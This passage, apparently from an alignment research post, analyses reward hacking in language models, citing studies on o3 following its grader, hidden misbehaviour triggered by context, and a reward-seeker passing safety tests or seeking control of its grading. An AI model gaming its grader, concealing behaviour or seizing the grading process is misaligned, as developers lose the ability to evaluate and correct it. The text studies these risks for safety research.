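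But trying to do what the developers intend also works on every kind of task. Variety alone favours both of these general strategies over narrow habits, but neither over the other. Mistakes in the grading favour pleasing the grader. If the grader scores the wrong answer higher in 2% of the 1,000 rounds, pleasing the grader earns more than doing the right thing in 20 rounds and never earns less. On this reasoning, better graders would reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, but more training with the same flawed grader would not.

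Mistakes in grading can also affect behaviour well beyond the original task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025, summarised by Højmark and colleagues) found that models trained on obvious reward hacking behaved worse on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to do things it believes its developers oppose. But Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such measures can hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

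### What a reward-seeker has learned to want

Humans mostly don't pursue genetic fitness, but the late version of o3 followed its grader more than the early version did. More training seems to have brought the model closer to its training signal, which one wouldn't expect from the human case. This result also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that training hard on an exact criterion doesn't create an inner goal of satisfying it. The difference probably arises because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about graders.

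The critics' preferred comparison, between gradient descent and human learning, does no better. Barnett and colleagues, like Pope, make this comparison, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". They point out that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. But as Pope noted, people don't value reward itself, and the late version of o3 seems to have been more interested in reward than people usually are.

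The model still didn't do what its developers wanted. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a failure of outer alignment than of inner alignment, because the model followed the scoring even where the scoring departed from the developers' intentions. MIRI's warning that you don't get what you train for holds up if "what you train for" means what the developers intended, but much less well if it means what they rewarded. Evolution can't illustrate this distinction, because natural selection had no intentions that could differ from its scoring.

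This distinction affects which remedies work. Moving the coin around would correct the agent that always ran to the right, because it would start to lose rewards. A reward-seeker would not lose rewards in such a test, because it behaves well when the grader is right and is rewarded for behaving badly when the grader is wrong. Choosing revealing test cases is one of the main advantages developers have over natural selection, but it helps much less against a model that optimizes for the grade itself.

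Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks because it already happens, so these results fit their preference for evidence over analogy. The results give less support to their confidence in repeated testing and correction, since a reward-seeker can pass a safety test for the same reason that it passes any other test. Yudkowsky and Soares were right in this case to expect that good behaviour under training would be weak evidence about motives.

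Højmark and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim. The first would presumably keep looking for a grader to please, and might try to take control of the grading, while the second would stop seeking approval once graders could no longer change it. Both could have produced the same numbers in the promise-breaking test.
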